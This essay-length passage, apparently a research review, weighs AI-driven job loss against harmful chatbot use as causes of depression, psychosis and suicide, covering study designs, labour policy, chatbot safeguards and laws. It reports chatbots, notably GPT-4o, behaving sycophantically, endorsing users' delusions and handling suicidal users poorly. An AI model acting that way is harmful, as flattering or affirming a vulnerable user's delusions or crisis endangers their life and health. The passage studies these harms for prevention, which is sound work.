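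Researchers also have no unexposed society to compare with. They can compare places or occupations that adopted AI to different degrees, but this misses any effect common to all of them. If AI reduces hiring by 10% in slow-adopting regions and 15% in fast-adopting ones, the difference is 5 points, a third of the true effect in the fast-adopting regions. Fear of replacement is probably even harder to detect this way, because people everywhere read the same forecasts. Comparing the present with the years before ChatGPT avoids that problem, but the pandemic makes some of those years a poor baseline.

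Whether to adjust for the other cause depends on which pathway a study is about. In a study of job loss, later chatbot use is a mediator. If the study compares people with the same level of use, it finds 10 extra cases among people who aren't heavy users and 28 among those who are. Weighting these by how common heavy use is among employed people gives an average of 11.8, which leaves out the harm that job loss did by changing people's use. Mathieu and colleagues raise the same objection to adjusting for mental disorders in studies of unemployment and suicide.

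In a study of chatbot use, however, earlier job loss is a confounder, and not adjusting for it exaggerates the harm from chatbots. Suppose that 10% of the people in the example have lost their jobs. Heavy users have 19.0 cases per 100,000 and other people have 10.8, a difference of 8.2. But a quarter of the heavy users have lost their jobs, compared with 8% of everyone else. The heavy users would have had 12.5 cases per 100,000 without heavy use, so heavy use adds 6.5. The survey by Perlis and colleagues could contain this kind of error.

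If job loss leads people to use chatbots more, a statistical model that includes both, with one figure for each, would not give two comparable effects. The figure for chatbot use might be roughly right, but the figure for job loss would leave out the part of its effect that came through chatbot use. If heavy use began first and contributed to the job loss, the problem would be reversed. Researchers therefore need to know when each person lost their job and when their heavy use began.

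### Studies that could separate the pathways

Linked records would supply those dates. Kaspersen and colleagues linked Norwegian records of unemployment and prescriptions. A similar study could add chat records from people who agreed to share them, and check whether their use rose before or after they received notice. Psychiatrists already see the value of such records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Researchers could detect a shift to five hours a night from times and durations alone, but they would need to read the conversations to learn whether the chatbot had endorsed a delusion.

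People who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't, and someone who believes that a chatbot has entrusted them with a secret is unlikely to share theirs. At the invented rates, following 100,000 people for a year after a job loss would also produce only about 12 cases among the 30,000 heavy users and 14 among the other 70,000, too few to detect even a doubling of risk reliably. Depression is far more common, so a much smaller study could examine it.

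Changes in a chatbot's behaviour can serve as natural experiments, because an update reaches people whether or not they have just lost a job. April to September 2025 may be a useful period to study, because the harm began then in most of the 86 reports to The Human Line Project that gave a date. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

That timing is weak evidence. ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month, the number of users was growing, and the project began collecting reports in August, when memories of the spring and summer were fresh. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* acknowledges that the pattern may only reflect growing use, and recommends tracking future harms against model updates.

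A company could produce much better evidence by releasing an update to randomly chosen users a few weeks early and comparing signs of crisis between them and the users still waiting for it. If it also knew, with users' consent, who had recently lost a job, it could test for causal interaction directly. At the invented rates, making a chatbot safe for heavy users would prevent 20 cases per 100,000 among those who had lost their jobs and 2 per 100,000 among those who had not. But because this kind of experiment compares two versions of a chatbot, it can't show what would happen if people had no chatbot at all.

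**Layoffs with staggered timing** could do the same for the labour-market pathway. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims teams with software at ten offices, one every two months, in the order that the offices' computer contracts expire. Staff at the later offices are then a comparison group for staff at the earlier ones. If researchers surveyed everyone from the start, they could see whether chatbot use rose after each round of layoffs and whether depression rose most among the people whose use had changed.

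The weakness of this design is that staff at the later offices will hear about the earlier closures. Imagine that depression rises from 5% to 10% at an office that closes, and from 5% to 7% at offices due to close later. The comparison gives an effect of 3 percentage points when the true effect is 5, because expecting to lose their jobs is already harming staff in the comparison group. Researchers should count exposure from the first announcement instead of the last day of work, and include similar workers at companies with no planned closures.

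A trial among people who have just lost their jobs would test the part of the harm that depends on chatbots. Researchers can't ethically assign people to lose work, but they could randomly offer some participants help to limit late-night personal chatbot use while leaving them free to use AI for job applications. Zhao and colleagues have shown that some regular users will accept a two-week break. The trial could measure loneliness, sleep and depression, but it would be far too small to detect effects on psychosis or suicide.

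Questions at clinical intake would be the easiest improvement. Sakata thinks clinicians should ask about AI use as routinely as alcohol or sleep, according to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. They should ask about work in the same conversation. The most useful questions establish the order of events: when the patient first heard that the job was at risk, when it ended and whether AI took over the work, when chatbot use increased and what it was for, and when a friend or relative first noticed a change. Patients in crisis may misremember, and both patients and relatives tend to look for an explanation, so it would help to check their answers against pay records and chat histories.

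Answers from patients alone can't show that either exposure raises the risk, because many healthy people also lose jobs or use chatbots heavily. Researchers would have to put the same questions to similar people without the illness. For a rare illness, they could then estimate causal interaction without knowing any of the four rates. In the invented example the relative risks are 4 for both causes, 2 for job loss and 1.2 for heavy use, and

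4 − 2 − 1.2 + 1 = 1.8.

The extra cases from the combination are therefore 1.8 times the number that would occur with neither cause. With a baseline of 10 per 100,000, that gives the same 18 cases as before. A few hospitals using the same short list of questions could start collecting the data now, but they would have to pool several years of patients to get a precise enough estimate.

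## Measures that reduce each kind of harm

Governments have tried for decades to limit the harm of unemployment, so researchers can compare rates of suicide and depression with and without a given policy. Companies began changing chatbots to protect users' mental health much more recently, and most of the evidence is about what the chatbots write rather than how it affects users. None of the studies described here tested a measure on people who had lost work to AI.

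### Spending on getting people back to work

An *active labour market programme* uses public money to help unemployed people find work, through training, help with job searches, subsidised jobs in companies or jobs in the public sector. Some programmes also penalise people who don't look for work. Two analyses of European countries suggest that spending on these programmes weakens the link between unemployment and suicide.

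Stuckler, Basu and colleagues (2009) studied 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007 in *The public health effect of economic crises and alternative policy responses*. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, suicides among people under 65 rose by 0.79%, but this increase was 0.038 percentage points smaller for each extra US$10 per person that a government spent on active programmes. In *Economic shocks, resilience, and male suicides in the Great Recession*, Reeves, McKee and colleagues (2014) found that male suicides in 20 EU countries between 1981 and 2011 rose by 0.94% for each percentage point rise in unemployment. A later review, *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, reports that this increase was 0.026 percentage points smaller for each extra $10 per person spent. The abstract by Reeves and colleagues gives the reduction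 as 0.26% without stating the amount of spending, which would match the review if it means per $100.

These figures show how much the spending reduces the effect of unemployment on suicides, not how much it reduces the suicide rate itself. Mathieu and colleagues' description of them as 0.026% to 0.038% fewer suicides for each unit of spending can therefore make the benefit seem negligible. Suppose a country has 1,000 suicides a year among people under 65, and unemployment rises by five points. By Stuckler and colleagues' estimates, there would be about 40 more suicides. If the government were spending an extra $100 per person on the programmes, there would be about 21 more, so the programmes would prevent nearly half of the increase.

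At that rate, spending about $208 per person would cancel the effect of unemployment. UCSF (2009), the university's account of the study, gives a similar threshold of $190 a year. However, the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.004 to 0.071 points, so the amount needed could be anywhere from about $110 to nearly $2,000. The estimates for men imply about $360.

The two analyses also support each other less than they seem to, because they cover many of the same countries and years and share three researchers. Reeves and colleagues accounted for permanent differences between countries, but a government that expands its job programmes may change other policies at the same time. Karolinska Institutet (2022) notes that welfare spending seems to have softened the effect on suicide in Scandinavia, but it is hard to tell which part of the spending did this.

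An Italian study described by Mathieu and colleagues found a benefit only among men aged 45 to 54 in central Italy. The Italian researchers suggest that spending $125 per person was too little to help more widely. The result could also be due to chance, because they looked separately at men and women of several ages in several regions.

Active programmes may also help with milder problems. In *Social protection spending and inequalities in depressive symptoms across Europe*, the least educated men had more depressive symptoms than the most educated, but the gap was about half as large in countries that spent more on active programmes (0.85 points on a symptom scale, compared with 1.67). The gap among women was also smaller in those countries.

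None of these studies shows whether the benefit came from training, subsidised jobs or something else. This is a serious gap in the evidence on AI-related job loss, because retraining a claims handler for another job that AI soon takes over would do little for her.

### A week of job-search training

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence about workshops for unemployed people. *Impact of the JOBS Intervention on Unemployed Workers Varying in Risk* (Vinokur, Price and Schul, 1995) reports on the JOBS II trial, which began in 1991. At four unemployment offices in Michigan, the researchers recruited people who had been out of work for no more than 13 weeks. They randomly assigned 1,249 people to a workshop and 552 to receive a booklet about looking for work.

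The workshop took five mornings of four hours each, in groups of about 16. Participants practised job-search skills, solved problems together and prepared for setbacks such as rejection. The trainers included social workers and teachers who were looking for work themselves and had about 240 hours of preparation.

Over the first six months, the workshop mainly helped people at high risk of depression, meaning those who already had more symptoms, had more money trouble and were less assertive. Vinokur, Schul and colleagues (2000), in *Two Years After a Job Loss*, found that the workshop group was still doing better after two years, with more people in work, higher earnings and fewer symptoms of depression. People who started with little motivation or little sense of control over their lives gained the most.

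*Interventions to reduce the impact of unemployment and economic hardship* (Moore, Kapur and colleagues, 2016) found a small average effect on symptoms, 0.06 on a standardised scale. Among high-risk participants, the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. The workshop group also had 0.61 times the odds of probable major depression, but there was no significant difference on a nine-point scale of how likely each person was to have major depression. The result for major depression therefore depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for a probable case.

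Forty-six percent of the people offered a place in the workshop never came. An average that includes them understates how much the workshop helped those who attended, but many people might also stay away if a government offered the same workshop. The researchers also excluded people with very high depression scores, because they wanted to prevent depression rather than treat it. The trial therefore can't show whether the workshop would help someone who is already seriously depressed.

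Moore and colleagues reviewed 11 trials with 5,303 participants, and five of those trials tested this kind of training. The original version, JOBS I, had no overall effect on depression, and its researchers found a benefit for high-risk people only when they analysed that group afterwards. JOBS II was a better test because its researchers identified high-risk people in advance. A Finnish version slightly reduced depressive symptoms without getting more people into work, which suggests that the training can help in some other way, perhaps by building confidence or giving people company. But a 2025 review, *Interventions to Foster Mental Health and Reintegration in Individuals Who Are Unemployed*, records no significant effect on depressive symptoms in the Finnish trial's 2002 report.

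Two trials of group cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, had different results. In the first, among long-term unemployed professionals, 34% of those who had the therapy found work, compared with 13% of those who didn't. In the second, a much shorter course didn't help people in disadvantaged areas, and their feelings of hopelessness may have increased.

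All 11 trials had a high risk of bias, partly because participants knew which kind of help they were getting. None of them measured suicide. Moore and colleagues give a rate of 11.4 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which would mean fewer than one a year among all 5,303 participants. The idea that job-search training prevents suicide therefore rests on the assumption that whatever reduces depression also reduces suicide.

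Training may also help individuals more than it helps unemployed people as a group. For example, 100 people might compete for 50 jobs. If 20 of them take a workshop and 15 of those are hired, only 35 of the other 80 get jobs. A trial would find that the workshop works very well, but 50 people would still be out of work. The workshop would reduce unemployment only if it helped employers fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. JOBS II took place while the job market was getting worse, so its benefits don't depend on a boom, but it can't show what would happen if everyone in a shrinking occupation had the same training.

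### Income and job security

Studies disagree about whether unemployment benefits prevent suicide, partly because they measure benefits in different ways, as the table shows. The rows for Stuckler et al. and Reeves et al. rely partly on Mathieu et al.'s account, and the last two rows rely on it entirely.

| Study | Places | Measure of benefits | Did benefits weaken the link between unemployment and suicide? |
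|---|---|---|---|
| Stuckler and colleagues | 26 EU countries | Total spending | No |
| Reeves and colleagues | 20 EU countries | Income replaced per unemployed person | No |
| Cylus and colleagues | US states | Maximum payment and how long it lasts | Yes, by a small amount |
| Norström and Grönqvist | 30 countries | Generosity, waiting times and conditions | Yes |
| A study of benefit access | US states | Share of unemployed people who receive benefits | Possibly, but not significantly |

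Total spending is a poor measure of generosity. A country that pays $10,000 each to 100,000 unemployed people spends the same as one that pays $5,000 each to 200,000, but someone who loses a job in the first country gets twice as much. Spending also rises automatically when more people lose their jobs, which is when suicides tend to rise. These problems don't explain the whole disagreement, because Reeves and colleagues looked at income per unemployed person and still found no effect.

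Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014), in *Do generous unemployment benefit programs reduce suicide rates?*, compared changes within US states between 1968 and 2008, so lasting differences between states can't explain their result. Norström and Grönqvist, who covered 1960 to 2012, found that suicides among men rose with unemployment in every region they studied except Scandinavia. Among women, they rose with unemployment only in Eastern Europe, where unemployment protection was weakest. But communism also collapsed in Eastern Europe during those years, which may have affected suicides for reasons unrelated to benefits.

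Generous benefits probably help a little. All of these studies compare whole countries or states, so researchers would learn more by following individuals whose benefits run out at different times.

Higher minimum wages are also associated with fewer suicides. Mathieu and colleagues report a US study in which a $1 increase was linked to 6% fewer suicides among adults with little education. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same study, but gives a range of 3.4% to 5.4%. The link was strongest when unemployment was high, and there was no link among people with degrees. Few graduates earn the minimum wage, so this pattern supports the view that the wage increases reduced suicides. Another analysis found 1.9% fewer suicides in the whole population for each $1 increase, although some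 studies have found no effect.

Mental health also improved among low-paid workers whose pay rose when Britain introduced a minimum wage. *Introduction of a National Minimum Wage Reduced Depressive Symptoms in Low‐Wage Workers* estimates the improvement at 0.37 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of antidepressants on depressive symptoms.

A minimum wage doesn't help people without a job, and many of the occupations most exposed to AI employ graduates, for whom the US study found no benefit. A minimum wage could still help people who end up in low-paid work because they can't get into those occupations.

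Laws against unfair dismissal may protect some workers too. Mathieu and colleagues describe a study of 18 European countries, Japan and South Korea, in which stronger laws were associated with fewer suicides among people aged 25 to 34 with regular contracts. Among temporary workers, only men aged 30 to 34 seemed to benefit. Such laws can slow layoffs, but they don't help people who can't find a job, and employers may hire less if dismissing people is harder. AI seems so far to have affected hiring more than layoffs, so stronger dismissal laws could protect older workers at the expense of younger ones.

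### Practical help for people in crisis

Some people who lose work can't concentrate on finding another job until someone has helped them with debts, rent or a benefits claim. A British service called HOPE offered this help to people who had come to an emergency department after self-harm, or in acute distress about money, work or welfare. In a small trial that Mathieu and colleagues describe, 13 people had a series of one-to-one sessions, mostly at home. A worker explained official letters, advised them on benefits and went with them to debt agencies. The worker also used motivational interviewing, a way of talking that helps people resolve mixed feelings about making a change. The comparison group received only details of organisations that could help.

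Participants and staff thought HOPE was useful. But this was a feasibility trial, which tests whether a larger trial would be practical, and it was much too small to show whether the service prevents self-harm.

A Japanese programme offers similar practical help on a much larger scale, without HOPE's emotional support. *Welfare policy and suicide* found 2.69% fewer suicides in cities after they introduced it, equivalent to about 763 fewer a year across Japan. The link was strong for the programme's employment training. The national suicide rate fell by 13% between 2012 and 2015, far more than the programme could explain, so something else was also reducing suicides. If that had a larger effect in the cities that adopted the programme early, the estimate would be too high.

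Researchers at Adelaide University want Australia to make work and unemployment central to suicide prevention. Their report recommends raising unemployment payments to a liveable level and replacing punitive requirements, such as the Work for the Dole scheme, with supportive employment services, and it calls for action on job insecurity and poor working conditions (Taylor, 2026, *Work and unemployment linked to Australia’s suicide crisis*). Taylor cites official data showing that people on unemployment payments are 2.8 times as likely to die by suicide. That figure includes the effect of social selection, so higher payments could not remove all of the excess risk.

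Studies of benefits disagree too much to support the claim by Toby Freeman, who led the project, that raising payments "has been shown to reduce suicide risk". Freeman also suggests that higher payments could help people who still have jobs but fear losing them, though nobody seems to have tested this. A worker who could afford to be unemployed for a while would have less to fear from AI. If Freeman is right, higher payments would be one of the few measures that reduce anticipatory harm.

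In Norway, people were most likely to start taking antidepressants in the month before they became unemployed, so help that begins with the first benefit payment may come too late for some. An employer that plans to replace a team with AI could offer job-search training and advice on benefits when it announces the layoffs.

### What companies can change in a chatbot

Most proposals for reducing harm through the interaction pathway concern the chatbot itself. A company can change how the chatbot responds to delusions and to suicidal users, how it behaves in long conversations, when it refers people to human help, and who is allowed to use it. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend several such safeguards but do not report tests of any of them.

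One proposal is that companies check models for sycophancy before release. A chatbot that agrees less with delusions should interrupt the feedback loop that reinforces them, but how it disagrees probably matters too. Clinicians learn to challenge distorted beliefs gently. If a chatbot bluntly tells a frightened man that nobody is following him, he may move to another chatbot that agrees with him.

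For long conversations, Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest detecting unusually intense use, prompting users to take breaks and encouraging them to sleep. These measures are inexpensive, and sleep loss appears in several of the case reports. But users can ignore a prompt, and someone who believes he is about to save the world has a strong reason to do so. A company could instead end the conversation or clear it from the chatbot's memory, but either step would also affect a novelist or programmer who is working late.

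When a user seems to be in crisis, Olisaeloka and colleagues want the chatbot to connect them quickly with a person. The simplest way is to show a phone number, but this helps only if the user calls and someone answers. Transferring the conversation to a trained counsellor would spare the user from having to call, but false alarms could overwhelm the service, because OpenAI's figures imply that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

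**Age limits** would protect some children and teenagers, including from the dependence on companion chatbots that has worried many parents. They would do little about psychosis. In the records that Bergson and colleagues studied, half of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were older than 27, and the youngest was 17. Companies would also have to check users' ages, either by asking for documents, which many adults would resent, or by guessing from how people write, which will sometimes be wrong.

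Clinicians can act without waiting for companies. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend agreeing with the patient on limits to chatbot use, restoring sleep, reducing drug use and involving the family. Twenty-four of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients had previously received outpatient psychiatric treatment, so a clinician might have had the chance to warn them. That proportion would be lower among people who become ill without reaching a psychiatric service.

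### Better answers and fewer illnesses

There is good evidence that newer models respond better. In simulations by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusions more often than GPT-4o did. Bergson and colleagues report that GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. These differences between models show that companies can reduce the problem without giving up chatbots.

OpenAI also reported improvements in October 2025, in the announcement that gave its weekly figures on users in distress. Clinicians who compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o in difficult conversations found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesirable responses in those about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. The company's automated test rated 92% of the new version's responses to serious mental health conversations as acceptable,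 compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5.

The automated result and the clinicians' 39% don't contradict each other, although the automated result looks much more impressive, because they use different older models for comparison. By the clinicians' figure, the new version still gave about six undesirable responses for every ten from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The company also decided what counted as a good response, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

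A large improvement in a chatbot's responses may not reduce illness by the same proportion. For example, an update might halve the share of replies that endorse a user's delusion, from 20% to 10%. A user who sends 30 messages about the delusion in one night would then get three endorsements on average instead of six. If each reply is independent, the chance of at least one endorsement falls only from 99.9% to 96%. If one endorsement is enough to keep the belief going, the update would achieve almost nothing. The benefit could also be proportionally larger than the drop in endorsements, if the first challenge persuades the user to stop and call a friend.

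Users can also switch to another product. ChatGPT was the chatbot named in 15 of Bergson and colleagues' 28 cases, so even a perfect update to ChatGPT might leave many cases unaffected.

Comparing the number of cases before and after an update won't show whether it reduced illness, because the number of users and the attention clinicians pay to chatbots are also changing. Releasing the update to randomly chosen users first would be a better test, but none of the studies described here reports a test of this kind that measured illness.

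### Laws on companion chatbots

Some governments now require companies to adopt specific safeguards. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break and repeat that it is not human at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue the company.

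As passed, neither law says how a chatbot should respond to a delusion. The reminders may not help much with delusions either, since many people in the reports to The Human Line Project already knew the AI was not human but believed it was conscious. Three hours is also a long time for someone in a crisis. The rules on suicide are more promising because they apply as soon as the user shows signs of risk, although a company could comply by displaying a phone number and letting the conversation continue as before.

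Both laws are aimed at chatbots that can keep up a relationship with the user. They clearly cover an app that plays a girlfriend, but it may be less clear whether they cover a general assistant that someone has come to treat as a friend. Much of the evidence on delusions concerns general assistants.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Such orders collect information and do not accuse a company of breaking the law. They could be valuable because companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots and publish little of it.

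### Measures that work whatever the cause

The researchers who asked GPT-4o about tall bridges posed as someone who had just lost a job. A barrier on the bridge would protect a real person in that position whether the job loss, the chatbot or something else had brought them there. Many suicidal crises are brief, so a delay can save a life. Purtle and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which barriers and similar changes reduced suicides by 86% at the places where they were built. Suicides at nearby sites rose by 44%, but total suicides by jumping in those cities still fell by 28%.

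The same reasoning supports limiting access to guns and poisons, but the evidence is less consistent. More than half of US suicides in 2020 involved a firearm. A review by the research organisation RAND, cited by Purtle and colleagues, found moderate evidence that waiting periods for buying a gun reduce firearm suicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce suicides overall.

For poisons, Purtle and colleagues cite a review of 62 evaluations and conclude that people rarely switch to another method. The figures they give don't clearly support this. After restrictions, the median change was 1.18 fewer suicides by poisoning per 100,000 people but only 0.09 fewer suicides by all methods, and the overall rate rose in many places. Other trends could have hidden a real benefit, but people switching methods could also explain why overall suicides fell so little.

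Purtle and colleagues point out that because suicide is rare, a study that finds no effect of a policy may have been too small to detect one.

**Access to treatment** matters for both pathways, and for outcomes other than suicide. Some US states have extended Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more adults, which can help those who lose their insurance along with their jobs. One study that Purtle and colleagues describe found 1.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 people a year in those states than in others, although at least one other study found no effect. Laws that require insurers to cover mental illness as well as physical illness were associated with fewer suicides too.

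Drinking can make a crisis more dangerous, whether the crisis follows a layoff or chatbot use. Purtle and colleagues describe a US study in which suicides rose by 16% when people reached 21 and could buy alcohol legally. Evidence on alcohol taxes is mixed. In one meta-analysis, five of 12 estimates showed significantly fewer suicides where alcohol cost more.

Crisis lines are available to anyone with a phone, and some evidence suggests that they prevent suicides. Mathieu and colleagues report that during the pandemic, helplines in France and Germany received fewer calls about suicide when governments provided more generous income support. This hints at a link between income and calls about suicide. But infections were rising at the same time, and callers may simply have been more worried about those.

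Services also have to reach people who don't ask for help. Moore and colleagues cite a study of British coroners' records from 2010 and 2011, in which most people whose suicides seemed to be related to the recession still had jobs. They had not been in contact with psychiatric services, and few had recently seen a GP, so better psychiatric care alone would not have reached many of them. Staff at job centres, banks and debt agencies might have met some of them, and Mathieu and colleagues recommend training such staff in suicide prevention. Some people may also mention suicide only to a chatbot, and a good response could help them even if their distress began with a layoff.

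## Should effort follow the larger source of harm?

If AI harms more people by taking their jobs than through their chatbot use, it may seem obvious that most of the money and attention should go to job loss. The argument has two premises:

1. Job loss causes, or will cause, more AI-related mental illness than chatbot use does.
2. Effort should go where most of the harm arises.

If both premises are true, most effort should go to the labour-market pathway. None of the writers discussed below makes exactly this argument, though some come close to its conclusion. The first premise may be true, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. The second is false as a general rule, because a large problem can be harder to reduce than a small one.

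### Suicides from a rise in unemployment

A post about anxious white-collar workers on IFP (2026), a New York University website, ends by asking how many more suicides AI will cause. For job loss, a rough answer comes from multiplying three numbers: the suicides in a year, the rise in unemployment due to AI in percentage points, and the proportional rise in suicides for each point. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, where AI adds one point to unemployment and each point adds 1% to suicides, the result is

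50,000 × 1 × 1% = 500 more suicides a year.

US figures are close to those in this example. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025. The labour force was 170.5 million in November 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), so one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people.

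Researchers disagree most about the third number. *The association of COVID-19 employment shocks with suicide and safety net use* cites Ruhm's estimate of 1.3% more suicides per percentage point of unemployment in US states, and a range of 0.79% to 4.5% from other studies. *Economic downturns and suicide mortality in the USA, 1980-2010* found about 350 more suicides after a downturn the size of the one that began in 2007, or 1.1% of the average yearly total in the study. Unemployment rose by about 4.6 points in that recession, so the increase is roughly 0.25% per point. But *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that an area's suicide rate in 2010 to 2016 was 1.7% lower for each point unemployment had risen there between 2007 and 2009.

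| Estimate | Change in suicides per point | US suicides a year per point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the range of other studies | +4.5% | +2,200 |
| Ruhm | +1.3% | +630 |
| Lowest in the range of other studies | +0.79% | +390 |
| *Economic downturns and suicide mortality in the USA, 1980-2010* | about +0.25% | +120 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | −1.7% | −830 |

Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. Finkelstein and colleagues compared areas with one another, so an increase in suicides that was the same everywhere would not appear in their results. They suggest that cleaner air may explain the fall. AI job losses might not bring cleaner air, so the estimates that show an increase may be a better guide to their effects.

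The estimates that link unemployment to more suicides have problems too. A study in *The Lancet*, reported by the Star Tribune, attributed about 1,500 US suicides a year to the recession, or about 330 for each percentage point rise in unemployment. But according to *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States*, later studies that accounted for earlier trends and seasonal patterns found little evidence of any effect. *Suicide and the Great Recession of 2007-2009* found a strong link between unemployment and suicide across the 50 states, but when age groups were analyzed separately, the link appeared only in middle age.

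Percentages are also easy to confuse with percentage points. Frasquilho and colleagues describe a study in which a 10% increase in men's unemployment was associated with 1.4% more suicides. That means 10% more unemployed men, not a rise of ten percentage points. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is a 25% increase, which would mean about 3.5% more suicides. Someone who read the 10% as ten percentage points would estimate an increase of only 0.14%, which is 25 times too low.

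Studies of individuals provide a rough check on Ruhm's estimate of 630 additional deaths. At the average US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, about 240 of the 1.7 million newly unemployed would die by suicide in a year anyway. Amiri's odds ratio of 1.87 would add about 210 deaths, and Milner and colleagues' relative risk of 1.15 would add about 36. If all 630 deaths were among the newly unemployed, their risk would be more than three and a half times the average. Either many of the deaths are among other people, such as partners and workers who fear for their jobs, or the estimate is too high.

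### A forecast that failed

In 2020 the Well Being Trust, a US foundation, made a more elaborate forecast of this kind. It started with the 181,686 deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs in 2018 and projected unemployment to 2029. The trust forecast between 27,644 and about 150,000 additional deaths, depending on the speed of the recovery, according to The Hospitalist.

US unemployment rose from an average of 3.7% in 2019 to 8.1% in 2020. By Ruhm's estimate, that rise would have added about 2,700 suicides. Instead, suicides fell by 3%, from 47,511 to 45,855, according to the CDC's *Suicide in America Declined During the Pandemic* (2021). Benjamin Miller of the Well Being Trust replied in Axios' *CDC* (2021) that deaths from drugs and alcohol were still rising. Those deaths did rise, but drug deaths were already rising before the pandemic, so this doesn't show that unemployment caused the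 increase.

Axios gave an early count of 44,834 suicides for 2020, about 1,000 fewer than the CDC reported seven months later. That revision is larger than the 630 additional deaths that Ruhm's estimate implies for a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment. If AI raised unemployment by that much, nobody could tell from the national total whether suicides had risen as a result.

### How many deaths chatbots would have to cause

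Ruhm's estimate implies that chatbots would have to cause about 630 suicides a year in the United States, or 12 a week, to match the effect of a one-point rise in unemployment. If AI had raised unemployment by only a tenth of a point, the number would be 63 a year.

The estimates for unemployment are already net of any suicides that a recession prevents. A fair comparison would therefore subtract the suicides that chatbots prevent from those they cause. If chatbots caused 700 suicides and prevented 200, the number to compare with the 630 for unemployment would be 500.

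An effect this large could easily go unnoticed. Suppose 100 million Americans use chatbots regularly. At the average rate, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year without any effect from chatbots. A 4.5% increase in their risk would add 630 deaths. To detect that difference reliably, a randomised trial would need more than 50 million people in each group for a year.

Nobody counts such deaths either. The psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ramos, said in *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that they knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Another Psychiatric Times commentary (2025) criticises technology companies for not looking systematically for adverse effects. OpenAI has since published its weekly estimates of users in distress, and hospitals have searched their records, but neither source shows how many people died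 because of a chatbot.

We can't measure the harm from chatbots by counting lawsuits. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions dozens of private suits against OpenAI. Some concern deaths, including a 15-year-old's, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs. But many bereaved families will never sue, and those who do may be wrong about the cause.

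OpenAI's figures imply about 55 million instances a year worldwide of a user showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, with many people counted more than once. If the chatbot's response caused a death in one of every 10,000 instances, about 5,500 people would die each year. At a rate of one in a million, about 55 would. No existing study can distinguish between these rates or rule out that the responses prevent more deaths than they cause.

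### When the ranking changes

Which pathway seems worse can depend on the outcome measured. For opioid deaths in the United States, the labour-market pathway is probably larger. Hollingsworth and colleagues' estimate implies about 650 more deaths a year for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, and there is no comparable evidence about chatbots. This is disputed, because Finkelstein and colleagues found that, in 2010 to 2016, deaths from suicide, liver disease and drugs together fell by 1.4% per point. For psychosis, chatbots may do more harm at present, because the evidence that job loss causes it is weak, but neither pathway has a reliable rate.

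Depression is common, so even a small change in risk can mean many more cases. If losing a job raised a person's risk of depression by five percentage points, 1.7 million job losses would cause 85,000 cases. An increase of 0.085 percentage points among 100 million chatbot users would cause the same number.

Finkelstein and colleagues found that mortality from all causes fell by about 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, which would be about 15,000 fewer US deaths a year at present. But the decline occurred only among people with no more than a high school diploma, so a laid-off analyst would be unlikely to benefit.

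The country also matters. Suicides fell in Canada during the pandemic, according to *Suicide reduction in Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic* (McIntyre, Lui and colleagues, 2021). Japan had about 11,000 more suicides than expected between March 2020 and February 2023, but *COVID-19 and suicide in Japan from March 2020 to February 2023* attributes less than 10% of the excess to unemployment. A calculation based on unemployment would have missed most of the Japanese increase, which was concentrated among women and younger people.

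Earlier recessions also affected countries differently. As unemployment rose, suicide rates stayed stable in Sweden and Finland and fell in Austria, according to LSHTM's *Recession linked to 10,000 suicides*. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* reports that in the 54-country study of the 2008 crisis, unemployment was associated with male suicides only in countries where unemployment had been below 6.2% before the crisis. The United States, with unemployment at 4%, would now be in that group.

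AI's actual effect on jobs matters most, because the calculation gives zero if AI adds nothing to unemployment. The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, but only because the labour force shrank. Employment fell slightly, by about 120,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job. AI may have discouraged some of them, though retirement and lower immigration could explain much of the change in the labour force.

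Job loss will probably cause more deaths than chatbot use if AI raises unemployment by several percentage points and governments do little in response. By Ruhm's estimate, a five-point rise would mean about 3,200 more US suicides a year. The effects on employment found so far are small enough that either could be the larger source of harm.

### What the next dollar buys

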